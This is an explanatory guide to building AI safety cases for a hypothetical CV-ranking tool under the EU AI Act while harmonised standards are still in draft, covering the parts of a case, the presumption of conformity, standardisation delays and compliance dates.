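# Building safety cases against standards that do not yet exist

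## What a safety case is and what a standard adds to it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to other fields where a failure can kill people, including carmaking, healthcare and the safety of high-rise buildings. In the last few years, AI developers and researchers have begun to adapt it to AI.

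The word "acceptably" normally gets its meaning from outside the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), for example, follows British defence policy, under which a system is acceptably safe once it has met its safety requirements well enough for the responsible officials to sign it off. This typically includes showing that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In other fields the test may be a regulator's approval or a list of compliance criteria.

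Many AI systems do not yet have that outside test. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, states its duties for sensitive, or "high-risk", uses of AI in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to standards, which are running late. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU amending law that postponed those duties, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and late national arrangements. A company preparing for the duties therefore has to argue that its system is safe enough before there is an agreed threshold.

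### The parts of a safety case

Much of the recent work on AI safety cases uses a scheme called "claims, arguments, evidence". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that explains why those facts make the claim true.

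A safety case can easily leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published case in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. Readers of such a case have to guess why the conclusion should follow from the test score.

A usable safety case also includes context, assumptions and defeaters. The context is the system version, users and decisions for which the claim holds. An assumption is something the author takes to be true without proving it. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would make a claim or a step of the argument fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, 2026) gives overly strict claims, unreliable evidence and gaps in reasoning as examples.

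The top claim deserves the most care, since the rest of the safety case exists to support it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its top claim is that the agent, including any updates over the next three months, has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in that time. The claim identifies the system, covers changes to it, limits the period and puts a number on the risk. According to the paper, the case does not yet argue that the agent is safe to deploy, only that someone could make such a case once the controls and the evidence exist. This is consistent with *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which recommends treating a system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

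### An example: a tool that ranks job applications

Suppose a software company with thirty employees sells a tool that ranks job applications, and a logistics firm buys it to fill warehouse and office jobs. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and markets it under its own name. The logistics firm is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work.

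The tool works much like the one Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. It first extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions, which is hard because CV layouts vary so much. It then turns that information into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), scores each applicant by how close their CV's vector is to the job's, and ranks applicants by score to produce a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The provider pays a larger company for access to the language model rather than training its own.

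This tool is a high-risk AI system under the Act. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives an almost identical ranking tool as an example. The same page exempts a system that only organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The provider falls under the high-risk rules because the tool ranks candidates, even though the recruiter can overrule the ranking.

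The safety case for such a tool has to cover risks to people's rights as well as physical harm, so "safe" has a wider meaning than it has in a nuclear plant. The Act's rule on risk management, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to analyse risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". The tool could cause physical harm if it puts someone without a forklift licence at the top of the list for a forklift job and nobody checks, but the main danger is to rights. The Commission's example is that a ranking tool could push down or exclude women, men or people with disabilities. A safety case can address this kind of risk. Lee and colleagues point to earlier work that places ethical principles such as fairness at the top of the argument. Unfair treatment is harder to measure than injuries, which an engineer can count, because it only shows up in a comparison between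 groups, and someone has to choose the groups and decide how large a difference matters.

A small part of the provider's safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

- Claim 1: Version 3 of the tool is acceptably safe for shortlisting applicants for warehouse and office jobs at this employer, where a recruiter makes every final decision.
- Argument: Claim 1 follows if the tool does not put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage and if recruiters catch the bad rankings that remain, because the provider's risk analysis found no other serious route to harm.
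- Claim 1.1: Changing the signs of gender or disability in an application alters the applicant's chance of reaching the shortlist by at most two percentage points.
- Evidence for Claim 1.1: A signed report on a test with 4,000 pairs of applications, identical except for those signs, in which the largest difference was 1.3 points.
- Claim 1.2: Recruiters overrule the ranking when it is clearly wrong.
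- Evidence for Claim 1.2: A trial in which twelve recruiters received shortlists with planted errors and corrected nine out of ten.

Claim 1 includes the context, so the case no longer applies if the employer starts using the tool to pick people for promotion. The case also assumes, though the list doesn't state it, that the language model has not changed since the test. Lee and colleagues warn that outside suppliers can update their models without notice. If that happens here, the test report no longer describes the tool in use.

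The argument also has defeaters of each kind that Gohar mentions. If the provider had claimed that gender *never* affects a ranking, a single counterexample would have disproved it. The evidence would be unreliable if the provider's own staff had written all 4,000 pairs and real applications look different. The reasoning also has a gap, because neither sub-claim covers the possibility that the tool garbles a CV with an unusual layout and a good applicant drops out before scoring. The provider could add a claim that the tool reads CVs correctly, or limit the tool to applications on a standard form.

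A sceptical reader would also ask where the two percentage points came from. The provider picked them. No rule or standard did.

### Safety cases and compliance cases

A safety case addresses whether a system is safe, while a compliance case addresses whether it meets each clause of a law or standard. Buhl and colleagues insist on this distinction. They say a safety case must be about outcomes, so it is not enough to show that the design follows safety standards or that the developer used state-of-the-art tests.

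A single document can still cover both risk and conformance. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) propose a safety case structure for automated vehicles with separate branches for risk, compliance with the law, and conformance with voluntary standards. In their experience, this separation makes discussions with outsiders clearer. They admit that the line between law and standard can blur, because a law may make a standard mandatory.

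The provider of the ranking tool could succeed at one kind of case and fail at the other. It might keep perfect logs, as the Act requires, and still sell a tool that pushes disabled applicants down the list, or it might sell a fair tool with incomplete instructions. But a full compliance case under the Act has to include a safety case, because Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after all safety measures "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider has to argue about outcomes to show this. The article does not specify who judges the risk or by what measure.

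Standards differ in how much of this argument they leave to the author. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014) broadly divides them into prescriptive standards, which place specific requirements on how developers work, and goal-based standards, which leave the method open but require a rigorous argument that the system has the right properties. A prescriptive standard for recruitment software might require the provider to run a particular test on a set number of applications. A goal-based standard might require the provider to show that no group suffers an unjustified disadvantage, and to justify the method used to show it.

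Safety cases are part of the goal-based approach. Buhl and colleagues trace their rise to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that fixed design rules did not push developers to examine their own systems thoroughly. To check compliance with a prescriptive standard, an assessor needs to know the methods it lists. Critics of goal-based standards say their flexibility requires more expertise, because the assessor needs to understand every method a developer might use and know how to evaluate arguments. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. According to Buhl and colleagues, practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

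UL 4600 and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 are two existing examples of goal-based guidance. UL 4600 covers autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) describes it as prescribing the content of a safety case, while Loba and colleagues note that it contains criteria for judging a case but no process or requirements for constructing the argument. Developers must therefore work out the reasoning themselves. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is more general. It sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of assurance cases, which include safety cases but can address any property the author wants to demonstrate. Neither standard gives the provider of the ranking tool a way to decide whether two percentage points is too much.

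Until a suitable standard exists, that provider has to work under a goal-based regime, because the Act sets goals and nobody has yet written the list of measures for meeting them.

### What a standard supplies

A finished standard can give the writer of a safety case a vocabulary, test methods, acceptance criteria (the stated levels of risk or performance at which a claim counts as met) and, in the EU, a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. Without a standard, the writer has to provide the vocabulary, methods and criteria, and the legal advantage is unavailable, with some small exceptions.

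The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", but "accuracy" has more than one meaning. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that in machine learning it means the share of predictions that are correct, whereas the Commission's request for standards uses it to mean a system's ability to do the job it was built for. If only two in every hundred applicants suit a job, a tool that rejects everyone is 98% accurate in the first sense but useless for hiring. Without a standard definition, the provider has to write its own and use it consistently throughout the case.

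Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider must set its measures and limits before it sees the results. The article does not name any metrics. The draft European standard on accuracy and robustness should help, since its drafters intend it to cover how providers select, measure and validate accuracy metrics. A provider that cannot rely on that standard has to design its own test and justify the design. In the example, the safety case would need a separate claim that paired applications are a suitable test, with evidence to support it.

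Acceptance criteria are the hardest gap to fill, and a finished standard may not fill it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to concentrate on procedure and leave the key value judgements to providers and, eventually, to enforcement agencies. They argue that European standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions and that experts do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many different uses. This is a prediction about an unfinished standard, but the reasons for it will still apply when the text is final. The provider of the ranking tool should expect to defend its two-point limit for a long time.

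### How the presumption of conformity works

EU product law has followed the same division since 1985. As the European Ombudsman explains, legislation sets out "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, European standards written at the Commission's request to support a particular law. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations. Their experts draft and publish the standards. The Commission then checks each one against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This last step, known as citation, gives the standard its legal effect.

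Under Article 40, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* page, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof. If a provider has followed the standard, an authority that doubts the system complies has to show that it does not.

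This protection extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act. If the provider of the ranking tool followed a cited standard on logging, the law would presume that its logs were adequate but nothing about bias. A provider that follows part of a standard can gain the presumption for that part. A draft gives no presumption, however close it is to the final text. Because the presumption can be overturned, a provider that has followed every clause still needs to know whether its tool treats applicants fairly.

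Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, and providers may show in other ways that they meet the law. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that EU product laws are supposed to be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance even where no standard exists. They doubt that the phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" is precise enough for this.

Some presumptions in the Act do not depend on a harmonised standard. Article 42 contains one, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the provider trains and tests a system on data that reflect the specific setting of its intended use, the law presumes that the system meets the Act's requirement to take account of that setting in its data. Testing the ranking tool on real warehouse and office applications from the right country could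 therefore bring a legal benefit as well as better evidence.

The ranking tool can still be sold without a standard. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the Act lets the provider carry out its own conformity assessment, the check before sale that a system meets the Act. Providers of biometric systems must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation designated to carry out such assessments, if no harmonised standard or equivalent Commission specification exists. The lack of a standard therefore changes what the small provider has to prove, and no outsider checks the proof before the first sale.

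### Fitting a safety case into the technical documentation

The AI Act requires technical documentation, though it does not use the term "safety case". According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, a provider must draw up this documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must demonstrate that the system complies with the Act and give authorities what they need to check this. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide.

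Annex IV, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex IV* page, lists the minimum contents of the documentation. These are largely descriptions, specifications, test reports and monitoring plans. A provider could put a file under every heading without explaining how the files together show that the system is safe. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* calls this kind of documentation an "implicit" safety case, in which the test results and inspection reports exist but nobody has written down the reasoning that connects them. Since Article 11 requires documentation that *demonstrates* compliance, a provider has good reason to write that reasoning down.

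One way to do so is to put the safety case at the front of the documentation and have each part of it refer to the Annex IV item that holds the details. For the ranking tool, the match would look roughly like this:

| Part of the safety case | Where it fits in Annex IV | Content for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Intended purpose and version (point 1) | Version 3, shortlisting for warehouse and office jobs |
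| Argument | Reasons for design choices (point 2); why the performance metrics are appropriate (point 4) | Why paired applications are a good test of unfair treatment |
| Evidence | Test procedures, logs and signed reports (point 2) | The report on 4,000 pairs; the trial with recruiters |
| Assumptions | Use of other companies' pre-trained systems; design assumptions (point 2) | The supplier's language model has not changed |
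| Acceptance criteria | Accuracy for specific groups (point 3); risk management system (point 5) | The two-point limit and the reasons for it |
| Defeaters | Limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes (point 3) | CVs that the tool cannot read correctly |

Annex IV also requires a provider that has not applied a cited standard to describe its own solutions, and much of the argument fits naturally in that description.

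The provider may be unable to get some of the material. Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements into a list of questions for recruitment systems and found that companies building on someone else's model depend on the model's supplier for technical information they need to show compliance. The company that sells the recruitment system is still legally responsible. If the supplier will not say what data it used for training, the provider should record the gap as a defeater and look for other evidence, such as more extensive tests of the finished tool.

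Researchers have already tried this form with a neighbouring EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for digital products and obliges manufacturers to show compliance through technical documentation. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes using AI to build 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system, covering seven of the law's requirements. Each case had claims, arguments and evidence drawn from the company's documents. The researchers evaluated the cases themselves, so the trial does not show how an authority would receive them. The cases are also closer to compliance cases than to safety cases, because they start from the law's requirements. The provider of the ranking tool could use the same method for individual articles of the AI Act, but it would still have to write the top claim, about what happens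 to job applicants.

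## Which EU rules and standards apply, and when

Before it builds a safety case, the provider of the ranking tool needs to know which rules bind it now, which will bind it later and which texts are only drafts. A case that treats a draft as settled may need rewriting when the draft changes, even if the tool stays the same. In early December 2026 the position is roughly as follows:

| Status | What it includes | What it means for the ranking tool |
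|---|---|---|
| Law that already applies | Bans on certain AI practices; AI literacy; governance and penalties | The provider must avoid banned practices and help its staff to understand AI |
| Law that applies later | The high-risk requirements, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | The provider has a year to prepare |
| Cited standard | EN 18286, on quality management | It supports the provider's management processes, but does not settle whether the tool is fair |
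| Draft standards | Risk management, logging, cybersecurity and others | They are useful guides without legal effect |
| Planned guidance | Advice and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale, due by 2 September 2027 | It should arrive three months before the requirements apply |

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers updated in October 2026. The high-risk requirements are the main exception. Rules for general-purpose models already apply, but the Commission has not yet requested standards for them.

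The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, from the summer of 2026, affects the evidence that the provider can collect now, because it lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as information about health, to detect and correct bias. One reason given in its recitals is to help providers prepare for the high-risk requirements. Providers may use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate and nobody outside the provider can access the sensitive data. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. If the provider invented its 4,000 pairs of applications, they are synthetic data, so it could use real applicants' disability records only after explaining what the pairs cannot show. It would also have to plan for the deletion, because a reviewer may want to check the result after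 the data are gone.

### How a European standard is made

A harmonised standard begins when the European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request, which they may accept or refuse. If they accept, their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text in working groups. The current request for the AI Act, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment.

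Once a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry, where national standards bodies vote and comment on it. It then has the prefix "prEN" and a cover page warning that it is "subject to change without notice". The committee works through the comments and normally puts a revised text to a final vote. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard and the European Commission begins its assessment. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this assessment as a substantive review of whether the standard is compatible with the Act, so citation is not automatic.

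EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to complete the process. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Countries had twelve weeks to vote and comment, and JTC 21's 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment. The final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in iTeh Standards' online catalogue. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records approval on 12 July and citation on 14 October, 94 days later. The standard took 349 days from the start of the enquiry to citation.

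A small company may also need to budget for the texts of the standards. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft on risk management, lists the draft from €173.40. The Commission's request refers to a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, so people can ask the EU institutions for them. That judgment does not obviously cover drafts.

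### Why the standards are late

The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, and they missed the deadline. *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet, April 2025) reported that they expected to finish in 2026.

On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one, M/613. It kept the list of standards but brought the technical requirements into line with the final Act. It also set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which was ten weeks away and earlier than the date the drafters had already given in public. The drafters missed that deadline too. A presentation from the Council of the EU gives the new deadline as August 2026, but the date in the request itself is 2025.

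Smith gives several reasons for the delay. The standards are complex, and the organisations writing them had limited resources and a tight timetable. The committee is one of the largest and most diverse in memory, so agreement takes time. The Act also calls for standards in areas where no state of the art exists. More time or staff is unlikely to solve this last problem, because a committee can only write down good practice once somebody has developed it.

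The Commission's request allows the drafters to use standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and its protection of fundamental rights. Many existing AI standards were written for other purposes, such as helping an organisation manage its own risks, so the drafters could not simply copy them. The draft European standard on risk management explicitly excludes that use and deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

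Late standards are common in EU product law. Smith's examples include a cement standard that has been under revision for more than a decade. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers wireless devices, no harmonised standard existed for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive assessments by notified bodies. The provider of the ranking tool avoids that expense because it can assess its own system, but Smith expects that showing compliance without a standard will be more complex and costly than following one.

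### The shortcut of October 2025

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up the work. On 30 September they postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the final vote if its enquiry had a positive result.

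Skipping the vote would defer comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A national body could point out a real flaw and still see the flawed text published. Providers would then build their systems and paperwork around that text.

Limiting the drafting group to experts who are already active makes it harder for newcomers to influence the text, although the Act requires CEN and CENELEC to seek balanced representation and effective participation by all relevant stakeholders. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) added to the pressure for a more open process.

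CEN-CENELEC defend the measures as exceptional and temporary. The working groups still receive each draft for final comments, and the enquiry is still open to all national members and stakeholders. Speed also matters, because a standard that arrives after the law applies is of little use to companies preparing for it. But if fewer people check a text before publication, the Commission is more likely to find problems during its assessment, and the time saved on the vote could be lost before citation.

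The first standard, EN 18286, does not settle the matter, since it seems to have had a final vote after all. The boards wanted the delayed standards available by the end of 2026, but most of them now look set to miss that date. A skipped vote would at first be convenient for a company working from a draft, because the committee would not yet have dealt with the comments and the published text should be very close to the enquiry draft. But JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication, so the convenience might not last.

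### Where each standard stands

The table below combines Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, with the iTeh Standards catalogue listings *AI Risk Management*, *AI trustworthiness framework* and *Artificial intelligence*. The expected dates come from the iTeh catalogue and have no legal force.

| Area | Standard or draft | Latest known stage | Expected publication |
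|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Approved 12 July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 | Published |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Submitted to enquiry 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Submitted to enquiry 7 May 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted to enquiry 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 | Not known |
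| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 | Not known |
| Data quality and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 | Not known |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18281 (computer vision only) and a broader draft | In development, July 2026 | Not known |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 | Not known |

No results from the three enquiries that began in May appear to be public yet. For comments on the risk management draft, the Swedish body SIS (2026) set a deadline of 1 July and the Finnish body SFS (2026) set one of 9 July, while the German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November. In October, the European Parliament's researchers still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development.

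Some of the drafts also depend on one another. A draft's "normative references" are other documents whose content forms part of its own requirements. The risk management and logging drafts list each other as normative references, so a provider cannot follow either one completely until both are final. The risk management draft also cites the logging draft by an older title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although the logging draft's drafters now treat these as three separate parts. The cybersecurity draft has no normative references, which makes it easier to use alone.

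For the ranking tool, the missing standards on bias and data quality matter most because its main danger is unfair treatment. As a rough guide, at EN 18286's pace of 349 days from enquiry to citation, a draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027. The shortcut could reduce that time, but the provider should plan its bias claims as if no cited standard will support them.

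### The new dates in the 2026 amending law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. Under that proposal, a further delay to the standards could also have delayed the rules.

The final law has fixed dates instead. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the requirements for Annex III systems by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I by a year, to 2 August 2028. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III deadline, and companies had to prepare for that deadline until then.

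Fixed dates let a company plan its budget and product releases, but leave it with the risk that standards and other support will be delayed again. Under the law's recitals, the Commission should have standards, guidance and other support ready "in due time", but the requirements will apply on the same dates even if it does not. If suitable harmonised standards are missing, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Kroet that the Commission might consider temporary alternatives, but the Digital Omnibus lists common specifications among the measures that were late.

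Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has mainly gained time. That is a fair description of the ranking tool's most difficult duty, since the provider must still show that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the law did make some practical differences, such as extending a simplified way of meeting the quality management requirement from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, which should include a software company with thirty employees.

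Makers of regulated products have more rules and standards to follow. The amending law moved machinery into a different part of Annex I, so the AI requirements for machines will come through separate rules under the Machinery Regulation, due to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those cited under the AI Act. The law also requires the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. These should build on the standards already cited under both laws, so delays to the general AI standards are likely to delay the specialised ones.

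### How much time the standards leave

The catalogue dates and the experience with EN 18286 allow a simple estimate. Suppose that CEN and CENELEC publish the risk management standard on 30 March 2027, as listed, and that citation takes another 94 days. The Commission would cite it on 2 July 2027, exactly five months before the requirements apply to the ranking tool. The same calculation for all three drafts gives:

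| Draft | Expected publication | Citation after 94 days | Time left before 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 12 January 2027 | 16 April 2027 | Seven and a half months |
| Risk management | 30 March 2027 | 2 July 2027 | Five months |
| Logging | 30 May 2027 | 1 September 2027 | Three months |

Because the risk management and logging drafts depend on each other, the provider may have only three months with both standards in their cited form.

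These dates could change a lot in either direction. When EN 18286 went to enquiry, the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gave its publication date as 31 January 2027, but it was approved more than six months before then. If the risk management draft went from enquiry to approval as quickly as EN 18286 did, it would be approved in mid-January 2027 and cited in late April, leaving more than seven months. That looks optimistic, because the German enquiry closed only in November. EN 18286 was approved 171 days after its enquiry ended. The same interval after the German deadline would put citation in early August and leave about four months.

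The 94 days are also a weak basis for a forecast because they come from a single standard. They run from approval, but the catalogue lists publication dates, and EN 18286 was expected to be published about three weeks after approval. Counting from publication would therefore shorten the estimate slightly. However, the Commission may need longer to assess a standard on risks to fundamental rights than one on management processes.

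The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, before the risk management and logging standards are expected to be published. The Commission extended the expiry date when it replaced the first request in 2025, and will probably have to do something similar again. A company following the drafts should watch for a change to the request in early 2027.

Five months is short by the EU's own earlier plans. The 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025 for standards that companies would need in August 2026, about fifteen months later, although the Commission's assessment would have taken up some of that time. This was still the official timetable in March 2025, when Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) published *European AI Standards*. They interviewed 23 leading European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, to study how companies, especially startups and small firms, were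 dealing with the planned standards. On the central estimate, the provider of the ranking tool would have about a third of the time in that timetable. It would also have to turn the standard into tests, records and procedures with far fewer people than a company like Mistral.

The provider should therefore build the case on the 2026 drafts and use the months after citation to check for differences. If it waits for citation before starting, it has to do everything in those months, including the tests with applications and recruiters.

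### The grace period for systems already on the market

A provider can avoid the rush by selling its system before the deadline. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, as amended, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly on or after the rules' start date. Under the amending law's recitals, this exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. One lawful sale before the deadline therefore lets later copies of the same model qualify without additional certification.

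If the provider sells version 3 of the ranking tool to the logistics firm in November 2027, it may therefore keep selling the same version in 2029. The exemption also covers deployers, including the logistics firm. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so that deadline would apply if the provider sold the tool to a city council.

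It is difficult to say what counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system that relies on the grace period may never have had such an assessment, which would leave no agreed baseline for judging later changes. Replacing the system's language model would risk counting as a significant change, and the model's supplier might replace it without asking the provider.

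The grace period gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. The incentive to launch early may do little harm if the system is ready, though it could tempt a provider to release one before testing is complete. The incentive to avoid changes is more worrying for AI, because regular updates are normal and often make a system safer. Suppose the provider discovers in 2028 that the ranking tool pushes disabled applicants down the list. Retraining the ranking model might count as a significant change and subject the tool to all the high-risk requirements, while leaving the fault in place would not, although the provider could still face claims under discrimination law.

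Commercial pressure may weaken this incentive, because customers may prefer a tool that meets the new requirements and a recruitment product that never improves will probably lose buyers. But the exemption has no end date for private customers, and it most benefits the companies that would find compliance hardest. A provider that intends to use the exemption would need dated records of both the first sale and the design at that time, including the version of the supplier's model, to show that later copies still qualify.

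## Choosing what to argue against while a standard is missing

Most of the high-risk requirements still have no cited standard, so the provider of the ranking tool has to measure its safety case against something else. The AI Act lets the provider choose what to use, but requires it to record that choice and how it meets the law.

### What the Act requires in place of a standard

Point 7 of Annex IV, as reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the technical documentation to list the cited standards that the provider has applied, in full or in part. If the provider has applied none, the documentation must give "a detailed description of the solutions adopted" to meet the high-risk requirements, and list any other standards and technical specifications used. Paragraph 1(e) of the Act's rule on quality management, on the European Commission's *Article 17* page, similarly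 requires the provider's written policies to name the technical specifications it will apply and, where cited standards are missing or incomplete, to state how it will comply.

The Article 17 entry is therefore a plan, and the Annex IV entry records what the provider did. For the ranking tool, the plan might state who picks a reference for each requirement, how often that person looks for new drafts and who approves a change. The record would show which references the provider used for version 3 and how.

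The sensible reading of point 7 is that the provider should describe a solution for each requirement that no cited standard covers. Point 7 asks for this description only where the provider has applied "no such harmonised standards", so now that EN 18286 has been cited, in October 2026, a provider that follows it might list it and leave out the description. But EN 18286 is about quality management, and the description has to cover the requirements for the system itself, such as risk management, data and human oversight. Article 17 avoids this problem because it also applies where the available standards do not cover all of those requirements.

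A small company can scale its quality system to its size, but Article 17 still requires the rigour needed to make the product comply. The provider of the ranking tool could let one person choose the references instead of setting up a committee, but it would still have to run the bias test, even with only thirty employees.

### An example: describing the solution for bias

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination. No standard on this is close to citation. The provider's description might look like this, again with invented details:

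- Requirement: Article 10(2), points (f) and (g), on finding and correcting bias.
- Cited standard: None on 5 December 2026. The European draft on bias, prEN 18283, is still in development, so the provider has not used it.
- Solution: The tool removes names, photographs and dates of birth before it scores a CV. The provider compares results for paired applications before each release and retrains the ranking model if the difference exceeds its limit.
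- Reason for the solution: Paired applications show whether a sign of gender or disability changes the result when everything else stays the same.
- Evidence: The signed report on 4,000 pairs, with the test logs.
- Other standards used: ISO/IEC 24027, an international document on bias in AI systems, for recording where the data came from.
- What the standard was not used for: The limit of two percentage points, which the provider set itself.
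- Known gaps: The pairs do not test for indirect signs, such as a career break due to illness. The supplier of the language model has not disclosed its training data.

The entry on what the standard was *not* used for is easy to forget. If the provider only wrote "ISO/IEC 24027 applied", a reader might assume that the standard also set the limit.

The *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, gives advice on how to fill in point 7. It came out of a pilot "sandbox", a programme in which companies develop AI systems under the supervision of public authorities. The guideline advises providers without harmonised standards to describe the measures that AESIA's other guides recommend for each requirement. They can also list published standards from bodies such as ISO, stating which part of the documentation each one supports. One of the guideline's two running examples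 is a system for promoting employees, which is similar to the ranking tool.

### Comparing the available references

The provider can choose from six kinds of reference:

| Reference | Legal effect | State in early December 2026 | Likelihood of change | Cost and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of the Act | Binding | Amended in July 2026 | Low | Free |
| Draft European standards | None | Three submitted to public enquiry, others in development | High | National bodies sell them; some drafts are readable online |
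| International standards | None under the Act | Published | Low | ISO and IEC sell them |
| Common specifications | Presumption of conformity | Apparently none adopted | Certain to end once a standard replaces them | Free once adopted |
| Commission guidelines | No presumption, but some influence on enforcement | Draft on classification only; advice on the requirements still to come | High until final | Free |
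| National guidance | None | Spanish guides available | High | Free |

#### The articles of the Act

The articles are the only reference that the provider has to meet in every case. The other references are ways of interpreting them. The articles are too general to design a test from, but a claim worded in terms of an article will still apply after any change to a draft standard.

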